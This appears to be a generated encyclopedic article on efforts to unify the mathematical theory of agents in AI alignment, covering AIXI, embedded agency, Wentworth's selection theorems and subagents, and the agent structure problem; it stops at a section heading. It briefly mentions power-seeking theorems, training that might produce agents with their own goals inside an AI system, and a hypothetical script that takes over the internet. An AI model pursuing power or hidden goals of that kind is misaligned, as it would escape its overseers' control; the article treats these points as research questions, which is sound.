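# Proposed unifying frameworks for the theory of agents in AI alignment

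## What a theory of agents is and what it would take to unify one

An agent is a system that chooses actions that steer its surroundings toward particular outcomes. People are agents, and firms, chess programs and AI systems that book flights or write software arguably are too. A theory of agents describes mathematically what parts such systems need in general, how they learn and choose, and how they behave in new environments. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them, have worked on this mathematics for more than a decade, mostly under the name "agent foundations". So far their results are separate. Several researchers have proposed frameworks to unify them, but they don't all mean the same thing by unification.

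### Why alignment researchers want the mathematics

Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) makes an unusually explicit case for developing a theory of agents. If researchers have a mathematical model of an AI system, they can try to prove that a design is aligned within the model, and then they only have to worry about whether the model's assumptions hold. She compares this to cryptography, where a security proof is very useful but doesn't protect a user who picks a birthday as a password. She also argues that experiments alone give little confidence about systems that are larger than the ones tested or work differently. And she thinks the theory's concepts are useful even without calculations, much as understanding heat and entropy helps an engineer think about engines.

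The approach has critics, mainly because so little of it involves experiment. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, writes that he spends his time reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and that he has never felt the need to run an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and current AI models, in his view, do not show the phenomenon. A commenter on the post replied that humans and current models are both available as test cases, and that a theory that applies to neither gives little reason for trust when the first dangerous systems arrive. The commenter also doubted Altair's favorite precedent, the theory of computation, because computation may be one of the few intuitive ideas that formalize nicely. This worry seems fair, since nobody knows in advance whether agency will formalize as well, and a proof cannot settle whether its definitions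 capture the right concept.

### The basic terms, in a garden

Take a controller that waters a garden bed. Each morning a sensor reports whether the sky is cloudy or clear, and the controller opens a valve or leaves it shut. It may or may not rain later that day.

The controller's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. "Open the valve on clear mornings, keep it shut on cloudy ones" is a policy, regardless of how the controller computes it. The environment is everything beyond the sensor and the valve. Formally, it is also a rule, one that gives the probability of each next observation given what the controller has done and seen so far. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat the two symmetrically, with the policy turning observations into actions and the environment turning actions into observations.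 Multiplying the probabilities from both gives the probability of any complete history.

Utility is a numerical score for outcomes. Suppose the owner of the garden scores each day like this:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Valve open | 2 (waterlogged) | 8 (healthy, but water costs money) |
| Valve shut | 10 (healthy, for free) | 0 (parched) |

Suppose also that rain follows 70 percent of cloudy mornings and 10 percent of clear ones. The expected utility of an action is its average score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On a cloudy morning, opening the valve has an expected utility of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8, and keeping it shut has 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. On a clear morning, the figures are 7.4 for opening it and 1 for keeping it shut. So the policy above is the best available, and it scores an average of 7.2 points a day if half of all mornings are cloudy.

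A cruder controller that opens the valve every morning would average 5.6. An agent's regret is the gap between what it achieved and what the best policy for its actual environment would have achieved. Here the regret is 1.6 points a day, or about 160 over a hundred days. Learning theorists like regret because it gives them a target that does not depend on how favorable the environment is. An agent can have low regret even in a desert, where no policy does well.

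A world model is information inside a system, or recoverable from it, that predicts how its environment responds to actions. Suppose two controllers both follow the best policy, and so behave identically. One stores the rain probabilities and the score table and calculates the average scores every morning. The other stores only two rules, "shut when cloudy" and "open when clear", which its maker worked out in advance. The first plainly contains a world model, but it is much less clear whether anyone could recover one from the second. Much of the theory of agents is about whether both designs remain possible in complicated environments, or whether good behavior eventually requires something like the first.

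### Why a single score

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which an agent's preferences determine numbers like those in the owner's table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method, which compares certain outcomes with lotteries. The worst outcome, a parched bed, gets 0, and the best, a healthy bed that needed no watering, gets 10. The owner then chooses between a bed that is certain to be healthy but uses some water and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If she is indifferent when the gamble has an 80 percent chance of the best outcome, the watered bed has a utility of 8, eight tenths of the way from 0 to 10.

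This works only if her preferences over lotteries hang together, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms spell out what that involves:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, she finds one at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain.
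4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble between B and some third thing C is at least as good as a gamble between A and C at the same odds.

Independence is the most important axiom. It requires that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect which one is preferred. The owner prefers a waterlogged bed to a parched one. Learning that hail has a 30 percent chance of flattening the bed whatever she does should not reverse her preference, since the risk of hail is the same either way.

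Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. Philosophers dispute several of the axioms, and people in experiments often violate independence without thinking they have made a mistake.

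Two features of the theorem matter for its later use in alignment research. First, it takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 removed that restriction by deriving both a probability function and a utility function from preferences, but it needs more axioms. Second, its conclusion is only that the agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Both garden controllers satisfy this, including the one that contains no numbers. Results of this kind are called coherence theorems. They show that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms, or avoid certain losses, acts *as if* it maximized expected utility.

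### AIXI, an ideal agent

The controller's maker knew the odds of rain, but some agents have to discover how their environment works. The standard mathematical model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It has three parts.

AIXI starts with a simplicity prior, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about its environment and gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. If "it rains exactly when the morning is cloudy" takes four fewer bits to write down than "it rains exactly when the morning is cloudy, except on every seventh day", then AIXI gives the first rule sixteen times the weight of the second.

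After each observation, AIXI updates by discarding every program whose output does not match what has happened. A cloudy seventh day without rain eliminates the plain rule and leaves the more complicated one, along with countless others that fit the record so far. The remaining programs and their weights are AIXI's world model.

Each observation comes with a reward, a number that plays the role of the utility score. In the garden, the owner would have to send the controller a grade every evening. AIXI considers every action it could take, every response that the surviving programs predict, and every further action it could take after that, up to some final step. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because if watering on a cloudy morning would teach it something useful for the next hundred days, the calculation already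 counts that benefit.

The whole model fits on one line. Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *k* is the present step and *m* the last one, and *U* is a universal computer that runs the program *q*:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The sum on the far right represents the first two parts, since it adds up the weights of the programs that reproduce the history. The alternating maxima and sums to its left represent the planning.

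*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) said that AIXI seemed to be "the first sound and complete theory of a universal optimal rational agent". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent gets a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the simplicity prior. It does not get the highest reward in every environment. No computer can run AIXI. Programs that approximate it exist and improve with more computing power, but the report still calls them impractical.

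AIXI has been a candidate for a complete theory of agents for a quarter of a century, and if it were enough, there would be little left to unify. Most alignment theorists start from it but do not think it is enough, and their reasons go beyond its uncomputability.

### The problems that embedded agency left open

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), first published as a series of web posts in 2018, sets out the main reason by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees a screen, presses buttons, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of it. She is also made of the same stuff, so the world can damage or alter her, and she can rebuild herself. The garden controller is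 in Emmy's position, because it sits in the flowerbed and its own valve might flood it.

From this Demski and Garrabrant drew four groups of open problems. Decision theory includes the puzzle of what "what if I did otherwise?" means for an agent that can reason about its own code. In their example, an agent choosing between five and ten dollars searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. With enough time it proves that taking the ten would yield nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because any statement that begins "if the agent takes the ten" is trivially true of an agent that never does. Embedded world-models covers reasoning by an agent too small to contain the truth among its hypotheses. It includes uncertainty about logical facts, models of one world at several levels of detail, and what happens to a goal when its terms turn out not to match reality. Robust delegation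 is about building a more capable successor that can learn its maker's muddled goals and will still accept correction. Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's parts from pursuing their own goals, including parts that a search process produces by accident.

*Embedded Agency* presents its four subproblems as aspects of one problem but offers no theory of it. Its concluding pages list what remains unclear about Emmy, its example of an agent inside the world, and describe the work as an intellectual puzzle about why the usual concepts transfer so badly to such agents. Researchers working on delegation and those working on counterfactuals shared a motive but little mathematics. Some repairs to AIXI have followed. Wyeth and Hutter favor a version that can reason about environments containing agents as powerful as itself, though it still assumes unlimited computing power.

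### Four things "unifying" can mean

One way to bring order to such a list is to use a common method for producing results. People who follow it prove theorems of the same general shape, even if one theorem is about markets and another is about bacteria. The theorems may still be impossible to combine, because each has its own assumptions.

Researchers can also agree on a question and use whatever mathematics they like to answer it. This approach requires the least from participants, but it only helps if someone states the question precisely enough that two people can tell whether they have given the same answer.

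A common notation lets people describe different agents and situations in one language, so they can compare them and notice when two problems are the same. It commits its users to little, since two people can draw the same diagram and disagree about what a sensible agent would do in the situation it shows.

The most demanding option is a single theory, a small set of definitions and principles from which the results follow. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does this on a small scale by deriving expected utility from four axioms. The claim that one framework contains another as a special case makes full sense only under this option, because it then requires deriving the second framework's results from the first.

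The five leading candidates spread across all four:

- Selection theorems, which John Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed in September of that year, are a common method: prove what kind of agent evolution, training or market competition will favor across a broad class of environments.
- The agent structure problem is a common question, whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal parts of one, which Wentworth developed in 2022 from a question of Garrabrant's and for which Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposed a mathematical form.
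- Causal influence diagrams, which Tom Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind began adapting from decision analysis for AI safety in 2019, are a common notation, a causal graph with separate nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities.
- The learning-theoretic agenda, which Kosoy launched in 2018, aims at a single theory of intelligent agents, with AIXI as its starting point and regret as its main yardstick.
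- Geometric rationality, which Garrabrant set out in late 2022, offers the seed of a single theory in one operation, an average that multiplies quantities where expected utility adds them, and he applies it to betting, bargaining and exploration.

The labels describe what each framework offers now, but some aim for more. Wentworth expects most of the core ideas behind selection theorems to eventually merge into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", perhaps only one, which would turn his method into a theory. The five frameworks are also not simply rivals, since Kosoy wants her theory to explain, among other things, how agents form by accident, and she cites Wentworth's program as related work on that question.

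## Selection theorems as a general method

Wentworth came to selection theorems through bacteria and financial markets. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he described how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. Its readings are very noisy because it is so small, so it tracks the sugar concentration over time. It keeps swimming while the trend is upward. When the trend turns downward, it stops, tumbles and heads off in a random direction. Biologists talk about the cell as if it collects information and makes decisions, but their working models are large systems of equations with no goals or beliefs in them. Wentworth wanted a way to get from the equations to the goals and beliefs, and he wanted the same for neural networks, which are just as hard to understand from their raw numbers.

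John Wentworth proposed studying a system through the process that produced it, such as evolution for bacteria, training for neural networks and competition for traders. Selection theorems are meant to show what kinds of agent these processes favor.

### The type signature of an agent

In programming, the type signature of a function specifies what kind of data goes in and what kind comes out. Wentworth uses the phrase more broadly for agents. In *Selection Theorems*, an agent's type signature consists of the answers to three questions:

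- Representation: what are the agent's main components, and what mathematical objects can represent them?
- Interfaces: what passes between the components, and between them and the environment?
- Embedding: how do these abstract components relate to the physical system that implements them?

For *E. coli*, a first guess might be that the cell has one component, a running estimate of whether sugar is increasing. Its input is contact with sugar molecules, and its output is a choice between swimming and tumbling. The embedding is surprising, because the estimate is physically the number of phosphate groups the cell has attached to a sensor molecule on its surface. That number stays high while the sugar concentration rises and drops back to a baseline when it levels off.

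Coherence theorems give answers to all three questions. The components are a utility function and a probability distribution, which both take the outcomes of bets as inputs. Observations update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the outputs are the actions with the highest expected utility. The embedding is minimal, since the agent interacts with its environment only through the bets and the theorems constrain only its behavior. Both garden controllers would get the same type signature.

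These theorems also assume part of the type signature before deriving the rest. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), a newcomer's explanation written for a student contest, lists the assumptions of a simple version: a measurable, interchangeable resource such as money, a set of possible states of the world, and a set of actions that are all bets, each of which uses some of the resource now and may pay out later. Bacteria have no obvious equivalent of money. Wentworth would prefer a theorem that derives the resource instead of assuming it. He also thinks the inputs to the utility function are wrong for people, who often care about things that nobody could settle a bet on.

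Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, asked why researchers shouldn't model human beliefs and preferences in whatever form suits their purpose. Wentworth replied that the system might not fit that form. For example, if a predictive model's forecasts cluster around two separate values, summarizing them as a single best guess with a margin of error will be misleading.

### Why a theorem need not mention selection

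Most of Wentworth's examples involve no evolution, training or competition. They typically show that any strategy without a certain form is dominated, meaning that some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. This supports a prediction about selection only if the better strategy is available, the selection process can find it, and the theorem's assumptions fit the process. Wentworth states these conditions in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021). Without them, a coherence theorem gives no reason to expect anything about real systems.

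Wentworth's broad list of examples includes the coherence theorems and a repaired version of the Good Regulator theorem, which covers when selection favors an internal world model. It also includes the Kelly criterion, which is unusual because it directly concerns which bettors' wealth grows fastest. Alex Turner's theorems, also on the list, show that the best strategies for most goals involve similar "power-seeking" actions, under some assumptions about the environment. Wentworth doesn't count them as selection theorems, but he thinks they might supply a stand-in for money in systems that have none. Another result shows that maximizing utility is equivalent to minimizing the length of a description under a fixed code. He calls this a very weak selection theorem, since it applies whether or not an agent is present.

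Linda Linsefors offered another candidate in the comments on *Selection Theorems*. She and three colleagues took learning algorithms designed for problems where only the chosen action matters, put them in environments that also respond to the probabilities with which the algorithm chooses, and proved some results about how the algorithms behave. Wentworth accepted this as a selection theorem. A definition this permissive carries some risk that the program becomes a label for theorems people would have proved anyway. The three questions give the program content because they let researchers check whether any two results describe the same part of the agent.

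### A market that refuses trades in both directions

Wentworth's most developed example starts from the fact that a financial market generally has no utility function, which economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent. Coherence theorems seem to imply that it should have one, and markets look like the ideal case for those theorems because they consist of bets and outsiders find it very hard to extract free money from them.

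Nate Soares, who argued with Wentworth about this, illustrated the point with two traders in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). Alice and Bob both own peppers and mushrooms, but Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Soares gives them logarithmic utilities, which rank holdings in the same order as these simpler scores:

- Alice's score = peppers² × mushrooms
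- Bob's score = peppers × mushrooms²

Soares made a slip in a derivative, so the traders in his example would still want to trade with each other at the price he gives. The holdings below avoid this problem:

| | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is rich | 80 peppers, 60 mushrooms | 10 peppers, 30 mushrooms | 90 peppers, 90 mushrooms |
| Bob is rich | 30 peppers, 10 mushrooms | 60 peppers, 80 mushrooms | 90 peppers, 90 mushrooms |

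In each row, Alice and Bob have nothing left to gain by trading with each other. Both value one more mushroom at about two thirds of a pepper when Alice is rich, and at about one and a half peppers when Bob is rich.

Now an outsider offers one pepper for one mushroom. If Alice is rich, she accepts, because her score rises from 384,000 to 387,099. If Bob is rich, he refuses, because his score would fall from 384,000 to 380,701, and Alice refuses too. The market owns the same goods in both cases, so no utility function over its total holdings can explain its behavior, which also depends on the distribution of wealth as a hidden internal state.

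In the table, the market starts in two different states. Wentworth makes a stronger claim, that a single market can end up in different states depending on the order of its trades. He told AXRP that a market might go from 100 shares each of Apple and Google to 150 of each by two routes, and that the prices it accepts afterwards could depend on the route. Neither he nor Soares gave a worked numerical example.

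An obvious repair is to let the market have preferences over who owns what. But then it has gaps in its preferences. Suppose Alice is rich and two offers arrive, each of which either trader can veto:

- Alice gives up 1 pepper, and Bob receives 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes it.
- Bob gives up 2 mushrooms, and Alice receives 3 peppers. Bob vetoes it.

So the market won't trade peppers for mushrooms or mushrooms for peppers. It also won't switch from either row of the table to the other, since Alice vetoes one direction and Bob vetoes the other. The market isn't indifferent between the rows, because an indifferent agent would switch for a small bonus, while Alice would refuse to become the poor trader even with ten extra peppers, which would only bring her score to 16,000. The market therefore violates completeness, the first of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

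Yet nobody can exploit it. Suppose a series of accepted offers left Alice and Bob with fewer peppers in total and no more mushrooms. Neither accepts an offer that lowers their own score, so both would be at least as well off as before. But then they could have divided their original goods in the same way and shared the missing peppers between them, making themselves better off without any outsider. They had already made every such improvement, so the series of offers cannot exist.

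Describing the market requires two utilities. The market accepts an offer only if neither utility falls, and it ends up at a Pareto optimum, where no available change would raise one utility without lowering the other. In type-signature terms, the agent's goal is a set of utilities, and Wentworth calls the holder of each one a subagent.

*Why Subagents?* (2019), his original post on the idea, generalizes this. Its example is an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza and both toppings to one, but won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. The agent behaves like a committee of two, one wanting only pepperoni and the other only mushroom, that changes the pizza only if neither member objects. The two members' scores are (0, 0) for plain cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both toppings. Wentworth argues that a committee like this can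 represent any preferences without cycles. An ordinary utility maximizer is the case with one member. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, and it is finite whenever the number of options is finite.

The argument covers only choices whose outcomes are certain. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* only conjectures that it extends to committees whose members have probabilities as well as utilities. Like the coherence theorems, the argument establishes only how the system behaves. Wentworth suspects that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several optimizers negotiating with each other, but the proof does not require a committee to have physically separate members.

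Soares objects that smart traders wouldn't pass up the two vetoed offers. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would end up where he started, so she could give him one and both would gain. Wentworth concedes that this changes his view somewhat, but he answers that no such argument will lead the pancreas and the thalamus to make side deals over energy. He is interested in markets and bacteria as they are, while Soares is interested in what very capable AI systems would do. (Wentworth has since moved some way toward Soares. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that agents with such gaps in their preferences will tend to make contracts that close them, which Elliott Thornley disputes.) Under a theory based on selection, Soares and Wentworth could both be right, since evolution and AI training need not favor the same bargaining abilities.

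### Building the theory from small results

The subagents argument covers only the form of an agent's goals, not its world model or internal architecture. Wentworth expected most selection theorems in the near future to be similarly narrow. He argued that if their assumptions are realistic enough, researchers can combine the theorems to rule out more and more kinds of agent. The hoped-for "Fundamental Theorems of Agency" would come later, and the program would be useful even without them.

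He also argued that newcomers could contribute without reading the whole alignment literature. He suggested starting from a fact about evolved organisms and generalizing it. For example, animals that never move usually don't develop brains, so perhaps there is a theorem about when any agent would develop one. He also suggested applying an existing theorem to a real system, seeing where it fails and fixing the theorem, as he had done with markets. People could also strengthen old theorems, unify two of them, or test them on real systems.

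The claim about preparation is plausible if it applies only to reading. Wentworth highly praised the newcomer's explanation for the student contest, though he corrected a technical point about type signatures. But explaining a theorem is much easier than proving one. Wentworth's own examples of progress draw on finance, logic and information theory, and he said he was looking for people with strong theoretical skills.

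### What the theorems would be good for

Rohin Shah, who summarized new alignment research in the Alignment Newsletter, questioned Wentworth about this in the comments on *Selection Theorems*. In a draft summary, Shah presented the theorems as a way to predict properties of the AI systems people build. Developers will presumably avoid systems that waste resources, so coherence theorems suggest they'll build systems that can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

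Wentworth thought this argument was valid but missed the more interesting uses of the theorems, particularly for understanding humans. Evolution also selects against waste, so by the same reasoning people should have utility functions, but they don't. He thought the reasoning was sound but that the existing theorems implicitly assume things that aren't true of people, such as having no internal state. A theorem with better assumptions could show what form human values take. Wentworth considered this question the main bottleneck to specifying what an AI should be aligned with. He pointed out that Shah's earlier writing had concluded that inferring values from behavior requires additional assumptions.

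Shah also asked how good theorems would lead to solutions if alignment turns out to be hard. Besides pointing to human values, Wentworth answered that training might accidentally produce agents with their own goals inside an AI system. Researchers could use selection theorems to identify the conditions that favor such agents and to learn what to look for in a trained network.

Shah rewrote his summary around these two uses. He still thought that coherence theorems imply little without a further assumption, such as that the agent values some resource only as a means to other things. He didn't expect any theorem to show that intelligence alone leads to catastrophe, and he was more excited about studying particular ways that advanced AI might be developed. But he thought the program was more useful than other alignment research he had seen proposed.

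Wentworth's *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* (2022) later described more concretely how selection theorems could help researchers who study the internals of neural networks. These researchers have to redo much of their work whenever a new design comes along. If they found a circuit that acts as a particular filter, a selection theorem would let them work backward to the feature of the training data that favored it. They could then work forward from that feature to find the corresponding structure in another network trained on similar data, even one with a different architecture. The obstacle, Wentworth wrote, was that "We need the actual theorems."

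### Agents or any product of optimization

DragonGod, a LessWrong user and one of the program's warmest supporters, thought it was too narrow. In a long review of the original post, DragonGod compared selection theorems to complexity theory. Any algorithm that sorts *n* items by comparing pairs needs on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case, regardless of the hardware or programming language. Similarly, theorems about what optimization produces in the limit might hold across very different AI designs.

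DragonGod objected to the word "agent". Base language models, trained only to predict text, are powerful but don't fit the traditional picture of an agent, and the systems that matter most might not either. All these systems are still products of optimization. DragonGod therefore proposed replacing agents with "artifacts", which include brains, trained models and sorting algorithms, and dividing selection theorems into two kinds. Constructor theorems would derive an artifact's properties from the objective that shaped it, while artifact theorems would infer the objective from the artifact.

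Wentworth didn't reply to the review, but his views seem closer to it than they first appear. He had already told AXRP in 2022 that he used "agency" as a name for a cluster of concepts, including intelligence, optimization and world models, which researchers would have to work out together, as Newton did with force and mass. He also described the aim as finding general properties of systems under selection pressure, and his favorite example, modularity, applies to many things that aren't agents. His plan for interpretability already uses theorems in both of DragonGod's directions.

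A more serious disagreement concerns the selection process. DragonGod would ignore everything about it except its objective and how strongly it optimizes. The theorems would then apply very widely, but evolution and neural network training don't go straight to the design that scores best.

### Optima that selection can actually find

Wentworth had raised this problem himself in the last of his three 2021 posts, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*. Most existing theorems are about optimal behavior, and he didn't expect the most important future results to come from studying it. Natural selection can't reach a design, however good, if every similar design is bad, and neither can gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that trains most neural networks.

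He proposed studying optima that are broad and robust. A broad optimum survives small changes to the design, such as mutations, so selection is much more likely to find it. A robust optimum survives small changes to the environment. Real selection processes sample only a limited number of situations, and the noise in those samples should favor designs that don't depend on exact details.

If a system has to be robust across environments, there is some reason to expect it to make its own decisions. Two fixed rules are enough for a garden controller whose maker knows the local climate. But if the same controller has to work in every climate, the maker does better to build one that learns the local odds of rain and chooses accordingly. Wentworth took the general form of this argument from earlier work on how training might produce optimizers, and thought that making it fully mathematical was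 promising.

Breadth might favor modularity, the division of a system into parts that interact only a little. If a part has many internal parameters but a simple connection to the rest, many changes to those parameters will leave the whole system working. This is an informal argument, and Wentworth's attempt to support it with calculus seems to point the wrong way. For a peak in performance *f* with two parameters, he measures breadth by the determinant

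$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_1^2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_2^2}-\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_1\,\partial\theta_2}\right)^2$$

The second term measures how much the parameters interact. The area around the peak where performance stays close to its best is inversely proportional to the square root of this determinant, so more interaction means a larger area. If both direct curvatures have size 1, an interaction of 0.8 makes the area about two thirds larger than it would be with no interaction. Wentworth concludes the opposite, that the peak is broadest when the parameters interact little.

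The evidence from biology is more encouraging, though its interpretation is open. Organisms are modular at many scales, and Wentworth cites simulations in which modular systems evolved when their goals varied in a modular way, but he knew of no general theorem that explains this. Steiner suggested that evolution may favor modular bodies because they allow a small mutation to make a large but workable change, such as adding a whole body segment, which is nearly the opposite of the argument from breadth. Researchers also lack a good definition of modularity. Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that the usual measures, which are based on how densely the parts of a network connect, miss the flow of information between subsystems, and that a theorem built on the wrong definition would need very restrictive assumptions to prove very little.

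## The agent structure problem

The calculating garden controller and the one with two stored rules behave identically. In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether such different designs can still behave identically as the behavior gets more impressive, or whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. He roughly defined agent-like architecture as a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

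Garrabrant didn't think the question was well specified. He wanted people to look for definitions that would make the answer yes without making it trivial, as it would be if agent-like behavior were defined as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. He mostly doubted that such definitions exist, but he thought looking for them might clarify what "agent-like behavior" and "agent-like architecture" should mean.

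The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table, which lists every possible history of observations with an action next to each. Such a table could copy any agent's behavior without modeling or searching. Garrabrant answered that something has to fill in the table, and perhaps only something agent-like can fill it in well. His longer version of the claim therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process used to find it. He includes the last because a very simple program could print every possible table, including an excellent one, but it might take an agent to pick that one out.

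By this standard, the two-rule controller isn't a counterexample either, because its maker did the modeling. The standard makes the claim easier to believe but less useful. An engineer inspecting a trained network wants to know whether the network itself plans, so it doesn't help her much to learn that either the network plans or something in its history did.

### What Wentworth would accept as a proof

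In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth had listed Garrabrant's question as one that the program should answer. In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered a $5,000 bounty to anyone who stated a precise theorem and proved it before Wentworth did. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) then explained which solutions he would accept as a judge.

According to the theorem, a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably has an internal world model and an internal search process. This probability approaches 1 as systems get larger or the optimization behind them gets stronger.

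Wentworth defines a search process as any part of the system that takes in a goal, from a fairly wide range of goals, and returns a plan for achieving it. It need not try out every action. The world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries, though he left open what these queries look like. Both parts must be modular, so that the goal and the plan carry all the information that passes between the search process and everything else. The calculating garden controller would pass this test if the owner could replace her score table with one that rewards a bog and the same calculation then produced a good plan for a bog.

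Coherence theorems get no credit because they concern only behavior. Wentworth would accept a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks. He expected someone to cite Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioral property. He considered this irrelevant because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs.

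That seems right about Rice's theorem, but the higher bar makes the claim hard to refute. Alex Flint, the most persistent critic in the comments, asked whether a single system that steers the world without modeling or planning would refute it. Wentworth said it could in principle, but that he might instead conclude the problem description had left something out.

### Flint's counterexamples

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, gave an informal argument for the claim. To control something far away, a system has to control the chain of causes leading to it and cancel out whatever else is acting on it. Both require prediction, so the system needs a world model. It will also face new disturbances, so it needs a general way to find responses. Ruthenis noted that the argument works only if the steering is robust. An ordinary thermostat doesn't need a world model, but a thermostat that keeps a room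 warm while a hostile civilization tries to cool it probably does. Wentworth replied that he had always meant to include robustness, and he added it to the problem.

Flint offered four systems that seem to steer the world without the right parts:

- A nuclear bomb reliably reduces distant objects to chaos. Eigil Rischel replied that chaotic states are a large share of the possible states, not a small one, as Flint had suspected. Adam Jermyn added that a bomb does the same thing regardless of its surroundings.
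- A virus makes a whole population cough. Jermyn answered that this works only until people develop immunity or vaccines.
- A computer waits a day and then uses a security flaw to take over much of the internet. Jermyn pointed out that a patch would stop it. Rischel argued that computers almost never contain such a script unless a person has put it there. Flint replied that atoms almost never form a person either, and that a person is much more complicated than the script.
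- An animal species spreads out and changes each place it colonizes. Here natural selection does the steering, and Jermyn found this the most confusing case. He thought one could call DNA a kind of world model and mating a very short-sighted kind of planning, but that the need for such caveats suggested these may be the wrong concepts.

Robustness deals fairly well with the first three. It doesn't deal with evolution, which Garrabrant had wanted his definition of architecture to include.

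Flint's best objection is an algorithm that plans without storing its overall beliefs about the world anywhere. A garden controller using it would start with some watering plan and repeatedly draw a handful of possible climates at random. It would check how well each climate fits the rain record and adjust the plan a little toward what would work in each, with larger adjustments for the climates that fit better. Flint argued that the plan should eventually converge to the one an explicit modeler would choose, though this generally takes more computation. Someone reading the controller's machine code might struggle to say which part is the modeling and which is the planning.

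Wentworth didn't respond to this objection. The algorithm does use knowledge about the world, since it compares possible climates with the evidence in every round, but it has no separate part where that knowledge is kept. So the objection counts more against Wentworth's demand for modularity than against the looser idea that competent systems must contain predictive information. Flint said it would be very interesting to prove that the most computationally efficient version has to keep its knowledge in a separate part.

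### The 2024 setup

In early 2024 Altair led a team of six that worked on the question for a few hours a week at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program. The project was too short to find and prove a theorem, so Altair tried to specify the mathematical objects that a theorem would need.

He starts with a policy and an environment that pass signals back and forth. The policy has a memory state *m*, and the environment has a state *s*. At each step the environment sends the policy one bit as an observation, and the policy sends back one bit as an action. A full cycle looks like this:

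$$s_{\text{next}}=\Phi_{\text{env}}\big(s,\ \text{act}(\Phi_{\pi}(m,\ \text{obs}(s)))\big)$$

The formula is evaluated from the inside out. In the garden, obs(*s*) is the sensor reading, Φ<sub>π</sub> updates the controller's memory with it, act determines whether to open the valve, and Φ<sub>env</sub> moves the garden to its next state. The state can include facts the sensor doesn't measure, such as soil moisture. The policy is separate from its environment, as in AIXI, so the setup leaves out the problems of embedded agency. Altair chose this separation partly to make progress easier.

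The problem also requires a class of environments and a class of policies. The environments have to be diverse, because a simple rule can perform perfectly in a narrow class. If every environment is a maze without loops, a policy that follows the left wall always gets out. The class of policies has to contain programs or mechanisms, not just mappings from observations to actions, or there would be no internal structure to look for.

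The next step is to run every policy in every environment for *t* steps and score its overall performance. Altair's most natural candidate for the score is expected utility, with more weight on environments that have short descriptions. This doesn't assume that successful policies are utility maximizers, since a policy can score well by other means. The last step is to discard every policy that scores below some threshold *r* and ask what the remaining policies have in common.

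To see how this filter works in a garden, suppose the controllers have to work in many climates, including one where morning fog usually burns off into a dry day and clear mornings often lead to storms. Rain follows 20 percent of cloudy mornings and 70 percent of clear ones. With the owner's original scores, and cloudy and clear mornings equally common, the two-rule controller averages 2.9 points a day and the best policy averages 6.9, so the gap grows by an average of 4 points a day. A controller that learns the local odds makes its mistakes early and then does nearly as well as the best policy. A longer test therefore makes it easier to tell the two controllers apart.

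### Why the filter needs a limit on length

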